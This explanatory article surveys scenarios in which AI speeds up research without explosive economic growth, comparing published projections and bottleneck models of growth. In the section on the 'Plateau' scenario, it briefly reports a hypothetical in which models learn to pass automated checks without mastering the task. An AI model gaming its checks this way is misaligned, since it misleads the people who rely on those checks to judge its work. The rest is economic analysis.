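# Scenarios in which AI speeds up science without explosive economic growth

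## What the scenario claims and how it is measured

In debates about the future of artificial intelligence (AI), a *moderate scenario* describes a future in which AI clearly speeds up scientific research, economic growth stays within historical experience, and no catastrophe occurs. Better-known accounts of capable AI describe far more dramatic change. *AI 2027*, a 2025 narrative by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, centers on an *intelligence explosion*, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research, which produces better AI, at an increasing pace.

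People can accept the moderate scenario and still expect AI to become very capable. In *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, Rinehart (2024) expected to live to see artificial general intelligence, or systems with the general cognitive abilities of humans. But he thought AI could revolutionise the world without explosive growth, and that even a doubling of productivity would be groundbreaking.

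### Capability, knowledge and growth

The scenario separates three quantities that people tend to treat as one: what AI can do, how much new knowledge results, and how fast the economy grows. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, practised forecasters and the public. They point out that any forecast of AI's economic effects is a joint forecast of what the systems can do and how far they spread. New knowledge, such as proofs, measurements and drug candidates, depends on both, because someone has to put a capable system to work on research. It is the hardest of the three quantities to measure, since counts of papers or patents are poor stand-ins for it.

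Either of these quantities can grow faster than the other. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the research institute of the AI company Anthropic, models the US economy to 2030. In its most extreme case, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by then and GDP grows 15 percent a year, yet the faster discovery of ideas raises labour productivity by well under one percent. Nearly all of the extra output comes from AI doing existing work. In the model, physical tasks hold back research and new ideas accumulate slowly, so four years is too short for those ideas to matter much. The model also leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation, so Korinek and colleagues regard their estimate as a likely lower bound.

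Over a longer horizon the ranking may change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary with the same title as the paper, reports that the surveyed economists, whose forecasts ran to 2050, agreed that AI's boost to scientific research had the most potential to raise GDP. Economic growth could also speed up without a matching speedup in science. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, imagined an economy growing ten times faster than today's in which fundamental physics advances no faster than it does now.

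*Gross domestic product* (GDP), as the Bureau of Economic Analysis defines it in *Gross Domestic Product*, is the total value of the goods and services a country produces, minus the value of the inputs used to make them. A bakery that sells a loaf for $4 and spends $1 on flour adds $3. Growth means growth in real GDP, which is adjusted for price changes. A theorem adds to GDP only through what someone pays for the work or for products that later depend on it. Much of what people do with AI at home is not counted, and Korinek and colleagues assign no value to it. Some of AI's benefit could therefore be real without raising measured growth.

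The statistic closest to technical progress is *total factor productivity* (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, sets out the method, which goes back to the economist Robert Solow:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × growth in capital) − (labour's share of income × growth in labour)

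Suppose output grows 3 percent in a year when capital grows 3 percent and labour 1 percent. Suppose also that capital earns 40 percent of income and labour 60 percent, roughly the current American split. Capital then accounts for 1.2 percentage points of the growth and labour for 0.6, which leaves TFP growth of 1.2 percent. Because TFP is a remainder, it also includes the effects of better management, economies of scale and the movement of resources between firms, so a rise in TFP does not prove that science has sped up. Building data centres can raise GDP even if the computers inside never contribute to a discovery, but it does not raise TFP by itself, because the formula counts the buildings and chips as capital.

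An invention affects GDP through *diffusion*, the spread of a technology into actual use, which can take a long time. By Rinehart's dates, electricity began to spread in the 1890s, overtook steam around 1920 and completed the transition in the 1940s, while automatic telephone exchanges took nearly a century to replace hand-operated switchboards. Even after a technology has spread widely, there may still be a *weak link*, a task that nobody can yet automate and that limits the output of everything that depends on it. How much a weak link matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one input or task can make up for less of another. If the elasticity is below one, the scarce task sets the limit. The argument that bottlenecks will keep growth modest even with very capable AI starts from the assumption that it is below one. Korinek and colleagues assume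 a value of 0.5.

### The growth arithmetic

Annual growth rates mislead because they compound. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) recommend first deciding how much richer a country will be in 15 years, then working back to the annual rate. An economy growing at a steady rate *g* will be (1 + *g*)^15 times its present size after 15 years. Doubling in that time requires a rate of 2^(1/15) − 1, or 4.7 percent a year, and growing tenfold requires 10^(1/15) − 1, or 16.6 percent.

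| Annual growth | Doubling time | Size after 15 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.35 |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2.0 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 4.2 |
| 16.6% | 4.5 years | 10 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 |

The top row is roughly the rate at which GDP per person in the most advanced economies has grown for 150 years, as Davidson shows in the full report behind his post, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). After 15 years, growth of 4.7 percent a year would make the economy nearly 50 percent larger than growth of 2 percent would, even though the difference in rates looks mild. "Moderate" therefore describes the growth rate relative to the historical record and does not mean that little would change. Further down the table, growth of 16.6 percent a year would make the economy a hundred times its present size in 30 years.

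In the table, growth jumps to its new rate at once, which is unrealistic. If growth stayed at 2 percent for the first five years, doubling by year 15 would require growth of about 6.1 percent a year for the remaining ten.

No one can read the growth trend from a single quarter. US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, after 2.2 percent in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The bureau had first estimated third-quarter growth at 3.4 percent. In the mildest scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI adds less than half a point to annual growth by 2030, which is smaller than that 0.9-point revision. If this scenario is correct, AI's effect will be hard to see in the quarterly data.

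### Where "explosive" begins

The usual threshold comes from Davidson, who defined *explosive growth* as growth of more than 30 percent a year in gross world product, the GDP of the whole world. That is about ten times the average rate since 1900, which is about 3 percent a year. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had used 20 to 30 percent to define "transformative AI". For comparison, the International Monetary Fund expected growth of 3.1 percent for the world and 2.3 percent for the United States in 2026, as reported in Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026).

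Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, made the definition more exact by requiring world output in a given year to exceed 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year. This excludes rebounds. If a disaster halved world output and the economy then grew 40 percent in a year, output would still be 30 percent below its level before the disaster, so the growth would not count as explosive.

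Some discussions use a lower threshold. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate in Asterisk between Besiroglu and the economist Matt Clancy, Clancy used 20 percent a year and noted that ten years at that rate would produce about as much progress as 90 years at the twentieth century's 2 percent.

Growth could be far above ordinary rates and still fall short of all these thresholds. Korinek and colleagues' extreme case has growth of 15 percent, which is half of Davidson's figure but still far outside the experience of the leading economies. Moll and Imas have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033, and they could win with growth at 12 percent. Showing that 30 percent growth is implausible therefore does not show that growth will stay moderate. That needs a separate argument, which discussions of this subject quite often leave out.

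### Scenarios and forecasts

A *scenario* is one coherent story about the future, while a *forecast* attaches a probability to an outcome. Climate researchers have long distinguished the two. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations' climate panel, describes scenarios as coherent, internally consistent and plausible pictures of a possible future, with no likelihoods attached. Korinek and colleagues give no probabilities for their scenarios, and neither does the British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which presents five futures for testing policy.

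A scenario can be useful even if it is improbable. Adding detail makes a scenario more vivid but less likely, because each added feature must also come true. The moderate scenario has three such features. A forecaster who gave each an 80 percent chance and treated them as independent would give the whole scenario only a 51 percent chance. The features are not really independent, since a catastrophe would affect growth, but the calculation shows why a scenario should not be judged by how natural it sounds.

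A *conditional forecast* is a forecast of one thing on the assumption that another has happened. Davidson put the chance that human-level AI arrives early enough for growth to reach 30 percent by 2100 at somewhat above 30 percent. In his conditional forecast, which assumes such AI, he put the chance of explosive growth at more than one in three. Multiplying the two gives his overall figure of at least 10 percent. Another forecaster could disagree with him on both probabilities and still reach 10 percent, by being nearly certain that the AI will arrive and very doubtful that explosive growth will follow.

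A *timeline* is a forecast of the date by which AI will reach a stated ability or effect. A timeline for human-level AI can serve as a timeline for explosive growth only if one assumes that such growth would promptly follow.

The word "moderate" has a second use that can cause confusion. Karger and colleagues asked their respondents about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. All three scenarios describe only capabilities, so the moderate one does not specify a growth rate or guarantee safety. Respondents were told that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of integrating new systems might delay actual use.

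### Two versions of the moderate scenario

Growth could stay ordinary for two different reasons. In the *capability-limited version*, AI's abilities level off or improve slowly. For example, in "Slow Burn", one of the British scenarios, progress slows, AI outperforms humans at only a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030, adoption is limited and the economic gain is minimal.

In the *growth-limited version*, AI's abilities keep rising but economic growth does not rise in step. Moll and Imas hold a view of this kind. They think that an explosion in capabilities is already happening and will continue, but that growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They offer 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, though they decline to call it a forecast.

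Evidence against one version may not count against the other. A new model that does research far better than last year's counts against the capability-limited version but is almost no evidence against the growth-limited one. A decade of 10 percent growth in the advanced economies would refute both. How capable AI already is also matters. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that leading models complete on their own about half the time. The Government Office for Science cites METR's finding that this length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The office cautions that the benchmark does not imply the same autonomy in other fields. Even so, if AI capabilities levelled off from here, they would do so at a high level, with systems that can do more than a chatbot.

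Neither version guarantees safety. The scenario's writer stipulates "no catastrophe", and that assumption needs a separate argument. Growth models do not provide one; Korinek and colleagues leave catastrophic risks out of theirs. Nor does slow progress rule out serious harm. The British set contains a second scenario on the same capability path as Slow Burn, "Open Frontier", in which security measures struggle to contain many harms, and the Government Office for Science warns that AI-enabled cyberattacks could do significant damage even without a dramatic improvement in capability. Low growth can even result from harm. Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth would require the economy to escape AI-driven cyber incidents that destroy economic value. An economy that failed to escape them might still grow at an ordinary rate.

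## Moderate scenarios that have been written

Very few published scenarios meet all three conditions of the moderate scenario. The closest are a projection of technical trends, two economic models and a handful of stories, and most of these were not written to describe ordinary growth. Several include either the faster research or the growth rate, but not both.

### A projection from computing power

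*AI in 2030* (2025), by Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, describes AI's use in research more fully than any of the other scenarios. Google DeepMind, a leading AI developer, commissioned the study, though Epoch AI states that the conclusions are its own. The projection starts with the computing power used to train AI models, which has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If that trend continues, the largest models of 2030 will be trained with about 1,000 times as much computing power as the largest of 2025. Epoch AI checked whether a shortage of money, data, chips or electricity would stop this growth before 2030. It found no clear obstacle, even though the hardware for training a single leading model would by then cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

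Epoch AI projected abilities from computing power by extending the trend in the best models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Computing power only partly explains these scores. On GPQA, a benchmark of PhD-level science questions, training compute accounts for a little under half of the variation between models. The method also works only for tasks at which AI has already begun to improve. Epoch AI's example of a task without such progress in 2025 was proving a substantial new theorem unaided, which AI systems did in 2026. Epoch AI presents its projection as a minimum, and that is the best way to read it.

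Epoch AI examined four fields:

- **Software engineering.** It expected AI to solve SWE-bench, a set of real problems from public code, in 2026. A harder set of research-engineering problems, each about a day's work for a person, would follow in 2027.
- **Mathematics.** AI could solve FrontierMath, a benchmark with problems up to expert level, as early as 2027. Systems that good might sketch arguments, find relevant results and turn proofs into a form that a computer can check.
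- **Molecular biology.** Predicting how small molecules bind to proteins was a few years from being solved, while predicting how any two proteins interact would take longer. By 2030 AI would also answer open-ended questions about laboratory procedures.
- **Weather forecasting.** AI already improved on traditional methods at ranges from hours to weeks. The remaining gains lay in rare events and in additional sources of data.

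Across these fields, work at a desk speeds up more than work in a laboratory. Medicines are the clearest case, because clinical trials take years and most drugs that regulators will approve by 2030 were already in development in 2025. Epoch AI, summarising its study *What will AI look like in 2030?*, predicted that few if any of those drugs would have benefited from the AI tools of 2025, let alone those of 2030. AI would affect early-stage drug research much sooner. As a possible exception to the slow pace of approvals, Epoch AI suggested that AI might help create new kinds of treatment that, like mRNA vaccines, developers can update without seeking approval from scratch.

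The study's main figure for researchers is a productivity gain of 10 to 20 percent within tasks. It comes from randomised trials that began in late 2023, in which software engineers used Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Epoch AI applied the result to mathematicians, theoretical biologists and others who do research at a desk. The evidence on programmers is uneven. Of seven studies that Epoch AI cites, six found that AI increased people's speed or output by 20 to 70 percent. The seventh, arguably the most thorough, found that AI slowed people down by 20 percent. Epoch AI also describes the 10 to 20 percent figure inconsistently, as a minimum for 2030 in the full study and as the gain that AI assistants would "eventually" bring in the summary.

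A productivity gain "within tasks" translates into a smaller overall gain when AI helps with only some of the work. Suppose a biologist spends half of the week at a desk and half at the bench, and AI raises productivity at the desk by 20 percent. The same research then takes 0.5 + 0.5/1.2 ≈ 0.92 of the time it used to, an overall productivity gain of about 9 percent.

Epoch AI gives no growth rate. It expects AI to be at least as important as the internet by 2030, which is consistent with ordinary growth, since the internet spread without an economic explosion. AI's capabilities rise throughout the projection, so if growth stayed ordinary, this would be the growth-limited version. But Epoch AI does not argue that growth would stay ordinary. The projection is moderate partly because it leaves out the mechanism that produces the dramatic scenarios, large-scale automation of AI research, which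 Epoch AI treats as a possible break from the trend.

### Two economic models

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study by the economist Tobias Sytsma for the American research organisation RAND, gives growth rates for two scenarios covering 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI helps people but never replaces them. In "Agent World", AI agents, which carry out work on their own, can take over any job and multiply as computing hardware becomes cheaper. Sytsma presents the two worlds as the extremes of a range of possibilities and does not predict either.

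In Tool World, output depends on capital, human labour and the level of technology, and AI affects only technology. A researcher with AI tools produces between 1.1 and 1.9 times as many ideas as one without. New ideas raise the level of technology, but each further advance takes more effort as knowledge accumulates. In Agent World, AI agents also join the workforce. Each does the work of one to ten people in production and is at least as good as a human at research. Since nobody knows the right values for these quantities, Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges.

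The modelled economy grows by an average of 1.8 percent a year without AI, 2.0 percent in Tool World and 5.8 percent in Agent World. By 2045 the Tool World economy is only 3 percent larger than it would have been without AI, even though researchers have been more productive for two decades.

The Tool World figure is probably too low. In Sytsma's model, AI tools speed up only research, so an accountant or programmer gets no direct benefit from them. Korinek and colleagues, whose model includes both research and ordinary work, attribute nearly all of AI's effect by 2030 to the ordinary work. Tool World also blurs the distinction between the two versions of the moderate scenario. Sytsma defines it as a world in which AI is never able, *or never allowed*, to replace people, so its effects are those of limited capability even though the limit could be a law.

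Agent World may be more informative about moderate growth than Tool World, because many of its runs produce growth that could be called moderate even though AI can do any job. Growth explodes in a few runs, but in half of them it is 4.6 percent a year or less, about the rate that Moll and Imas offer as a reasonable baseline. Twenty years at 4.6 percent would make the economy about 1.7 times as large as it would be without AI. The average across all the runs is 3.7 times, because the explosive ones pull it up.

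Whether a run is slow or fast depends mostly on how many agents a given amount of computing power can support and how much of its income society invests in that power. Growth rises only a little when agents make up 10 to 50 percent of researchers, and the very large gains come when they make up 90 percent or more. In about 2 percent of the runs, agents are so scarce and inefficient that Tool World grows faster.

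Sytsma assumes that agents are safe and that the economy absorbs them without friction, so the model cannot show that Agent World would avoid a catastrophe. By the model's estimate, staying with tools until 2045 would be worthwhile if the benefits it leaves out, such as safety and stability, were worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP, depending on how much risk people will tolerate.

The Anthropic Institute paper covers a much shorter period, up to the start of 2030, but its scenarios include AI doing ordinary work. Korinek and colleagues build each scenario from a few assumptions, mainly the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect, how often people use it for those tasks, and how much it saves each time. They also assume what share of the work AI does alone rather than alongside a worker.

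| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the economy that AI can affect | – | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | – | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cognitive work done with AI | – | 6% | 19% | 48% |
| Cognitive work fully automated | – | 3% | 14% | 43% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
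| Growth in the stock of ideas | 1.67% | 1.69% | 1.76% | 2.02% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the substantial scenario, AI can affect 30 percent of tasks and people use it 40 percent of the time, so it takes part in 12 percent of all work. Cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, account for about 62 percent of employment, so AI takes part in about 19 percent of cognitive work. AI does three quarters of that alone. Each use lowers the logarithm of costs by 0.45, a reduction of about 36 percent. Labour earns 60 percent of income, so total factor productivity rises by roughly 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3 percent. GDP rises more, mainly because firms add capital to run the automated work.

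The substantial scenario's growth of 5.4 percent is faster than in any year of the 1990s dot-com boom, which peaked at 4.7 percent in 1999. An economy growing 5.4 percent a year would double in about 13 years. The scenario is therefore near the upper limit of what can reasonably be called moderate.

These scenarios cannot show whether growth stays moderate because AI is limited or because people make little use of it. In the model, the share of tasks AI could affect and the share of that work for which people use it affect GDP only through their product. If AI could affect half of all tasks but people used it for just 8 percent of that work, it would take part in 4 percent of the economy's work, the same as in the modest scenario. With the same savings per use, GDP would also be the same, although this case is growth-limited and the modest scenario is largely capability-limited.

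The weak point of these scenarios is how they model research. Korinek and colleagues assume that research receives a set share of GDP, so AI speeds up discovery by enlarging the economy and, with it, the research budget. This raises the growth rate of ideas by only about a twentieth in the substantial scenario, from 1.67 to 1.76 percent a year, and by about a fifth in the extreme one. In the modest scenario, economic growth stays ordinary, but science speeds up very little.

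The public expects something close to the substantial scenario. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 and ran the median answers through the model, which put GDP in 2030 about 8 percent higher. The typical respondent thought AI would be able to do more than the substantial scenario assumes, but that a smaller share of its work would be full automation. On science, 39 percent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, while 40 percent thought it never would be.

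### Stories with a ceiling on AI

Narrative scenarios usually keep the future moderate by limiting what AI can do. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) wrote five scenarios in *Advanced AI* for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. They consulted experts and worked systematically through combinations of key uncertainties. The scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI progresses and whether one actor or many control the most advanced systems. Each scenario has two endings.

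The slowest scenario, "Plateau", is the clearest example of the capability-limited version. Developers use up the good data on the internet, and synthetic data proves an expensive and poor substitute. They then train models by trial and error, using software to check the answers, but the models learn to pass the checks without mastering the task. Investment dries up and progress levels off by late 2026, although real systems were still improving quickly then. AI nonetheless becomes a common tool for coding, research and medical diagnosis, with small models running on phones and laptops. The scenario has two endings, and only the happier one is really a plateau. In that ending, a last huge training run brings only modest gains, and by 2029 people regard AI as an ordinary technology. In the other, the run succeeds, capable agents spread without safeguards and a wave of cyberattacks follows.

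"Plateau" gives no rate of economic growth. The Centre for Future Generations drew on earlier projects that combine stories with numbers, including Shell's energy scenarios, but its own projections cover only the computing power used for training and the automation of AI research. A reader can infer that growth is unremarkable, especially since the story describes a looming recession in the United States.

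The Centre for Future Generations also does not regard a quiet future as likely. The key findings of *The future of AI*, the web edition of the scenarios, state that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely". The centre's press release has a stronger headline, *'Business-as-usual' AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis*. Neither statement rules out the moderate scenario as defined here, because the centre is talking about changes to work and culture, which it thinks even existing AI can cause.

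The neighbouring scenario, "Big AI", is a closer match. A few American companies sell agents that can handle projects of several hours but still need supervision. The agents speed up engineering and research logistics but cannot come up with promising hypotheses. By late 2028 many rich countries see modest but measurable increases in growth, and in one ending US growth rises by one percentage point. That ending goes wrong politically because a handful of companies become so powerful that governments struggle to challenge them.

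In these stories, rapid progress in AI tends to bring rapid economic growth. In one ending of "Take-off", the centre's fastest scenario, world growth reaches double digits by 2032. But in one ending of "Arms race", highly capable systems exist yet the economy gets little from them, because governments restrict the commercial use of AI after a nuclear standoff between the United States and China. Özcan and colleagues describe high capability without much growth as the product of a crisis, whereas Moll and Imas expect it to result from the way economies normally work.

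A story from June 2025 sets the ceiling much higher. Its three writers wrote it in response to the call for alternative timelines that came with *AI 2027*. They called it a "medium" scenario, in which AI has large effects but never reaches superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond any human's. They wanted to illustrate one plausible future in detail and expected to be wrong about much of it. By 2027 in the story, AI agents are reliable and can work on long projects, but they have stopped getting much cleverer. About 4 percent of people are still smarter than the best systems, because further gains in intelligence would take more computing power than anyone can supply. AI research is hard to automate for the same reason.

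This scenario has the most dramatic scientific progress of the group. By 2035, robots build and staff automated laboratories that test large numbers of drugs, and medical progress is three times as fast as in the mid-2020s and still accelerating. Cures for most cancers look likely within another decade, though fundamental physics remains unsolved.

It also fails to keep growth moderate. Systems of this kind are intelligent enough for most jobs, and once humanoid robots arrive, the story's economy grows by 20 percent a year in 2029. That is faster than the extreme case of Korinek and colleagues and equal to Clancy's threshold for explosive growth. Limiting AI's intelligence therefore does not guarantee moderate growth. For the capability-limited version to hold, AI has to level off before it can do most paid work, or robots have to remain scarce. The story also has humanity escape catastrophe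 largely by luck, so that outcome is an assumption here as well.

### Official scenarios and tool AI

Governments and international bodies have mostly sorted their scenarios by the pace of AI progress. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, sets out four scenarios ranging from stalled to accelerated progress. To construct them, the OECD drew on expert opinion and a trial version of its AI capability indicators. The paper is meant as a baseline for studying AI's effects. Hobbs and Docherty had also contributed to the Centre for Future Generations' project, so the two sets of scenarios are not entirely independent.

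The Government Office for Science likewise groups its five futures by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030, and treats adoption and the effect on jobs as separate uncertainties. This scheme allows a scenario with fast progress and ordinary economic growth, but only if someone chooses that combination, so a set organised mainly around the speed of progress can easily leave it out.

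The Foresight Institute, a non-profit, instead asked what people might choose to build. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote its two pathways to 2035, drawing on interviews with experts and several rounds of comments. In the "Tool AI" pathway, society relies on powerful systems that remain controllable and have little ability to act on their own. Like Sytsma's Tool World, this pathway limits AI's independence but not necessarily its usefulness to scientists. In its announcement, *Two new AI futures mapped out*, the institute offers the pathways as starting points for criticism and does not predict or endorse them. It also worked with the forecasting site Metaculus to publish questions about their main milestones, so outsiders can check the pathways against events.

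### How they compare

| Scenario | Ends | AI's effect on research | Economic growth | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2030 | Productivity in desk tasks up 10–20% | Not given | Growth-limited, if growth stays ordinary |
| Sytsma, Tool World | 2045 | Each researcher produces 10–90% more ideas | 2.0% a year | Capability-limited, possibly by law |
| Sytsma, Agent World | 2045 | Agents do research themselves | Median 4.6%, mean 5.8% a year | Growth-limited in the slower runs |
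| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 2030 | Almost none | 2.4% in the final year | Mixed |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 2030 | Growth of ideas up by a twentieth | 5.4% in the final year | Mixed |
| Özcan and colleagues, Plateau | 2029 | Better research tools | Not given | Capability-limited in one ending |
| Özcan and colleagues, Big AI | 2028 | Faster engineering, no original hypotheses | US growth up one point in one ending | Capability-limited |
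| "Medium" scenario | 2035 | Medical progress three times as fast | 20% in 2029 | Neither, because growth is too fast |

Few of these scenarios cover both research and growth. Epoch AI describes the research in detail but gives no growth rate. Sytsma calculates both, as do Korinek and colleagues, but Sytsma's Tool World leaves out AI's help with ordinary work, and Korinek and colleagues leave out most of what a capable AI researcher might add. None of the scenarios follows a particular advance, such as a new battery material or a cancer drug, from the laboratory to a factory or hospital and then to its effect on GDP.

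Most of the scenarios also stop by 2030, too soon for the drugs that AI helps to discover to reach many patients. Only Sytsma's model runs past 2035. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, a lasting increase in the research budget would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10 percent, but the gain by 2030 is only 0.6 percent.

The largest gap is in the growth-limited version. No one in this group has written a full account of a world in which AI does research better than people, discoveries multiply and the economy still grows at a familiar rate. The slower runs of Agent World come closest, but they consist only of simulation figures, with no description of what the agents discover or why the discoveries change so little.

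## The case that bottlenecks keep growth modest even with very capable AI

Economists have worked out in some detail why growth could stay modest even if AI is very good at the tasks it does. An economy needs many tasks done at once, so making some of them nearly free soon stops helping. Research also gets harder as knowledge accumulates, so a large increase in research effort yields a much smaller increase in technology.

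### Weak links in production

Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Journal of Economic Perspectives, 2026) that people now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test, and those decisions are weak links that limit overall productivity.

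A short formula captures the idea. Suppose that production requires many equally important tasks, and call the output of each task *y*. Total output *Y* is then

*Y* = [average of *y*^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is below one, the exponent on *y* is negative, so a task with enormous output adds almost nothing to the average and the scarce tasks dominate it. With σ = 0.5 both exponents equal −1, and the formula becomes *Y* = 1/(average of 1/*y*).

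In a simple example, an economy has 100 workers split evenly across ten tasks. The output of each task, *y*, is 1, and so is total output. AI then makes five of the tasks free and unlimited, so 1/*y* falls to zero for each of them. If the 50 displaced workers stay in those tasks, where they no longer add anything, the average of 1/*y* across all ten tasks drops from 1 to 0.5 and total output doubles. If they move evenly to the other five tasks, each of those has 20 workers and an output of 2, the average falls to 0.25, and total output quadruples.

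If this took 15 years, AI would add 4.7 percent a year to growth if workers stay in their current jobs and 9.7 percent if they move. With the ordinary 2 percent from other sources, total growth would be about 6.8 or 11.9 percent, so the model allows growth above 10 percent. But even an AI worker needs chips and electricity, so no real task becomes completely free, and an accountant cannot quickly become an electrician.

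Further improvements to the same tasks add less and less to output as those tasks become cheaper and their share of spending falls. If AI had made the five tasks only ten times as productive, with workers staying put, total output would have risen to 1.82, most of the way to 2. But the share of spending on those tasks would have dropped from 50 percent to about 9 percent. Real GDP weights each activity by its share of spending, so later improvements in those tasks would add little to it. Economists call this shift of spending toward slowly improving activities *Baumol's cost disease*. For example, computers have spread into nearly every workplace, but Jones's slides from May 2026 show that information technology's share of US value added has stayed at a few percent since 1985.

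The size of the gain depends on σ, on the share of tasks that AI takes over, and on whether workers move:

| Share of tasks made free | σ = 0.2 (stay / move) | σ = 0.3 (stay / move) | σ = 0.5 (stay / move) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.1 / 1.7 | 1.2 / 1.8 | 1.5 / 2.25 |
| Half | 1.2 / 2.4 | 1.3 / 2.7 | 2 / 4 |
| 90 percent | 1.8 / 18 | 2.7 / 27 | 10 / 100 |

*Total output, with output before AI = 1.*

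The "stay" figures use a formula from *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). If AI makes a share *s* of GDP free, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)). If every displaced worker moves, output rises by a further factor of 1/(1 − *s*).

Economists usually quote the smaller figures. Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP, so by this formula unlimited free software would raise GDP by only 2 percent when σ = 0.5. Jones and Tonetti count cognitive work as a third of GDP, and automating all of it without limit would raise GDP by 18 percent when σ = 0.3. Conversable Economist, a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article, summarises another illustration from the article, in which half of all economic inputs are taken over by AI and GDP rises 19 percent. The formula gives that result when σ = 0.2.

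These static calculations hold output in the remaining tasks fixed and estimate what free software would be worth if nothing else changed. They don't account for displaced programmers finding other work, or for software learning to do jobs outside the software industry.

The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), an opinion article by an Oxford academic, contains a simpler version of the argument. AI could double productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, but these make up only about 20 percent of the American and British economies, so total output would rise by 20 percent. In a weak-link economy, the gain would be only 11 percent if the elasticity of substitution between sectors (σ) is 0.5 and workers stay in their sectors. The 20 percent share is questionable, however, because the same article cites an estimate that up to half of American and British jobs are vulnerable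 to automation. If that estimate is right, AI would affect much more than these three sectors.

### What Jones and Tonetti find

Nobody has measured σ between tasks directly. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity between capital and labour, a related but different quantity. They used 0.5 in their January 2026 draft and 0.3 in the March one. By July the figure was 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a critique of their work. All three values are well below one, but the table shows how much the results change between them.

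The best evidence for weak links comes from history. Jones and Tonetti estimate that since 1950, machines in American business have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Yet their calculation suggests that most productivity growth came from automating new tasks rather than from improving machines at tasks they already did. If businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950 but machines had kept improving at the same pace, total factor productivity would have grown 87 percent less by 2023.

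For that estimate, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and judge in which years machines did them. They call this measurement "heroic". If automation actually happened at half the pace ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of the machines' lead in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

To look ahead, they build a model with a feedback loop in which new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the additional output pays for more research. They run it with two sets of values.

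In one scenario, AI continues the historical pattern of automation. Growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been at constant growth. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. In slides from about a month later, Jones gives a growth rate of 13 percent for 2040 in what appears to be an updated version of the same scenario.

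Growth is not moderate in the faster case, as the 2026 drafts and slides show. In the March version, income becomes infinite before 2060, which means only that the model stops describing anything real. But the simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, about double the actual rate, so its dates are probably too early even if the mechanism is right.

Growth in the very long run depends on the last few percent of tasks. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. If people must always do some essential tasks, growth eventually falls back towards the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5 percent a year by introspection. But if automation follows its historical pattern, growth is almost identical in the two cases for the next 75 years, so people living through the first decades could not tell from the growth rate whether an explosion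 was coming.

Explosive growth can also take a very long time to arrive. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti calculate a number, Φ, that measures how strongly the feedback loop amplifies itself. Growth accelerates without limit when Φ is above one, and their historical data gave a value of 1.4. A simplified version of the model reaches infinite income after 1/((Φ − 1) × *g*) years, where *g* is the initial growth rate. With *g* at 1.4 percent, that takes 178 years. We therefore can't infer much about growth in this century from a theorem that growth will explode.

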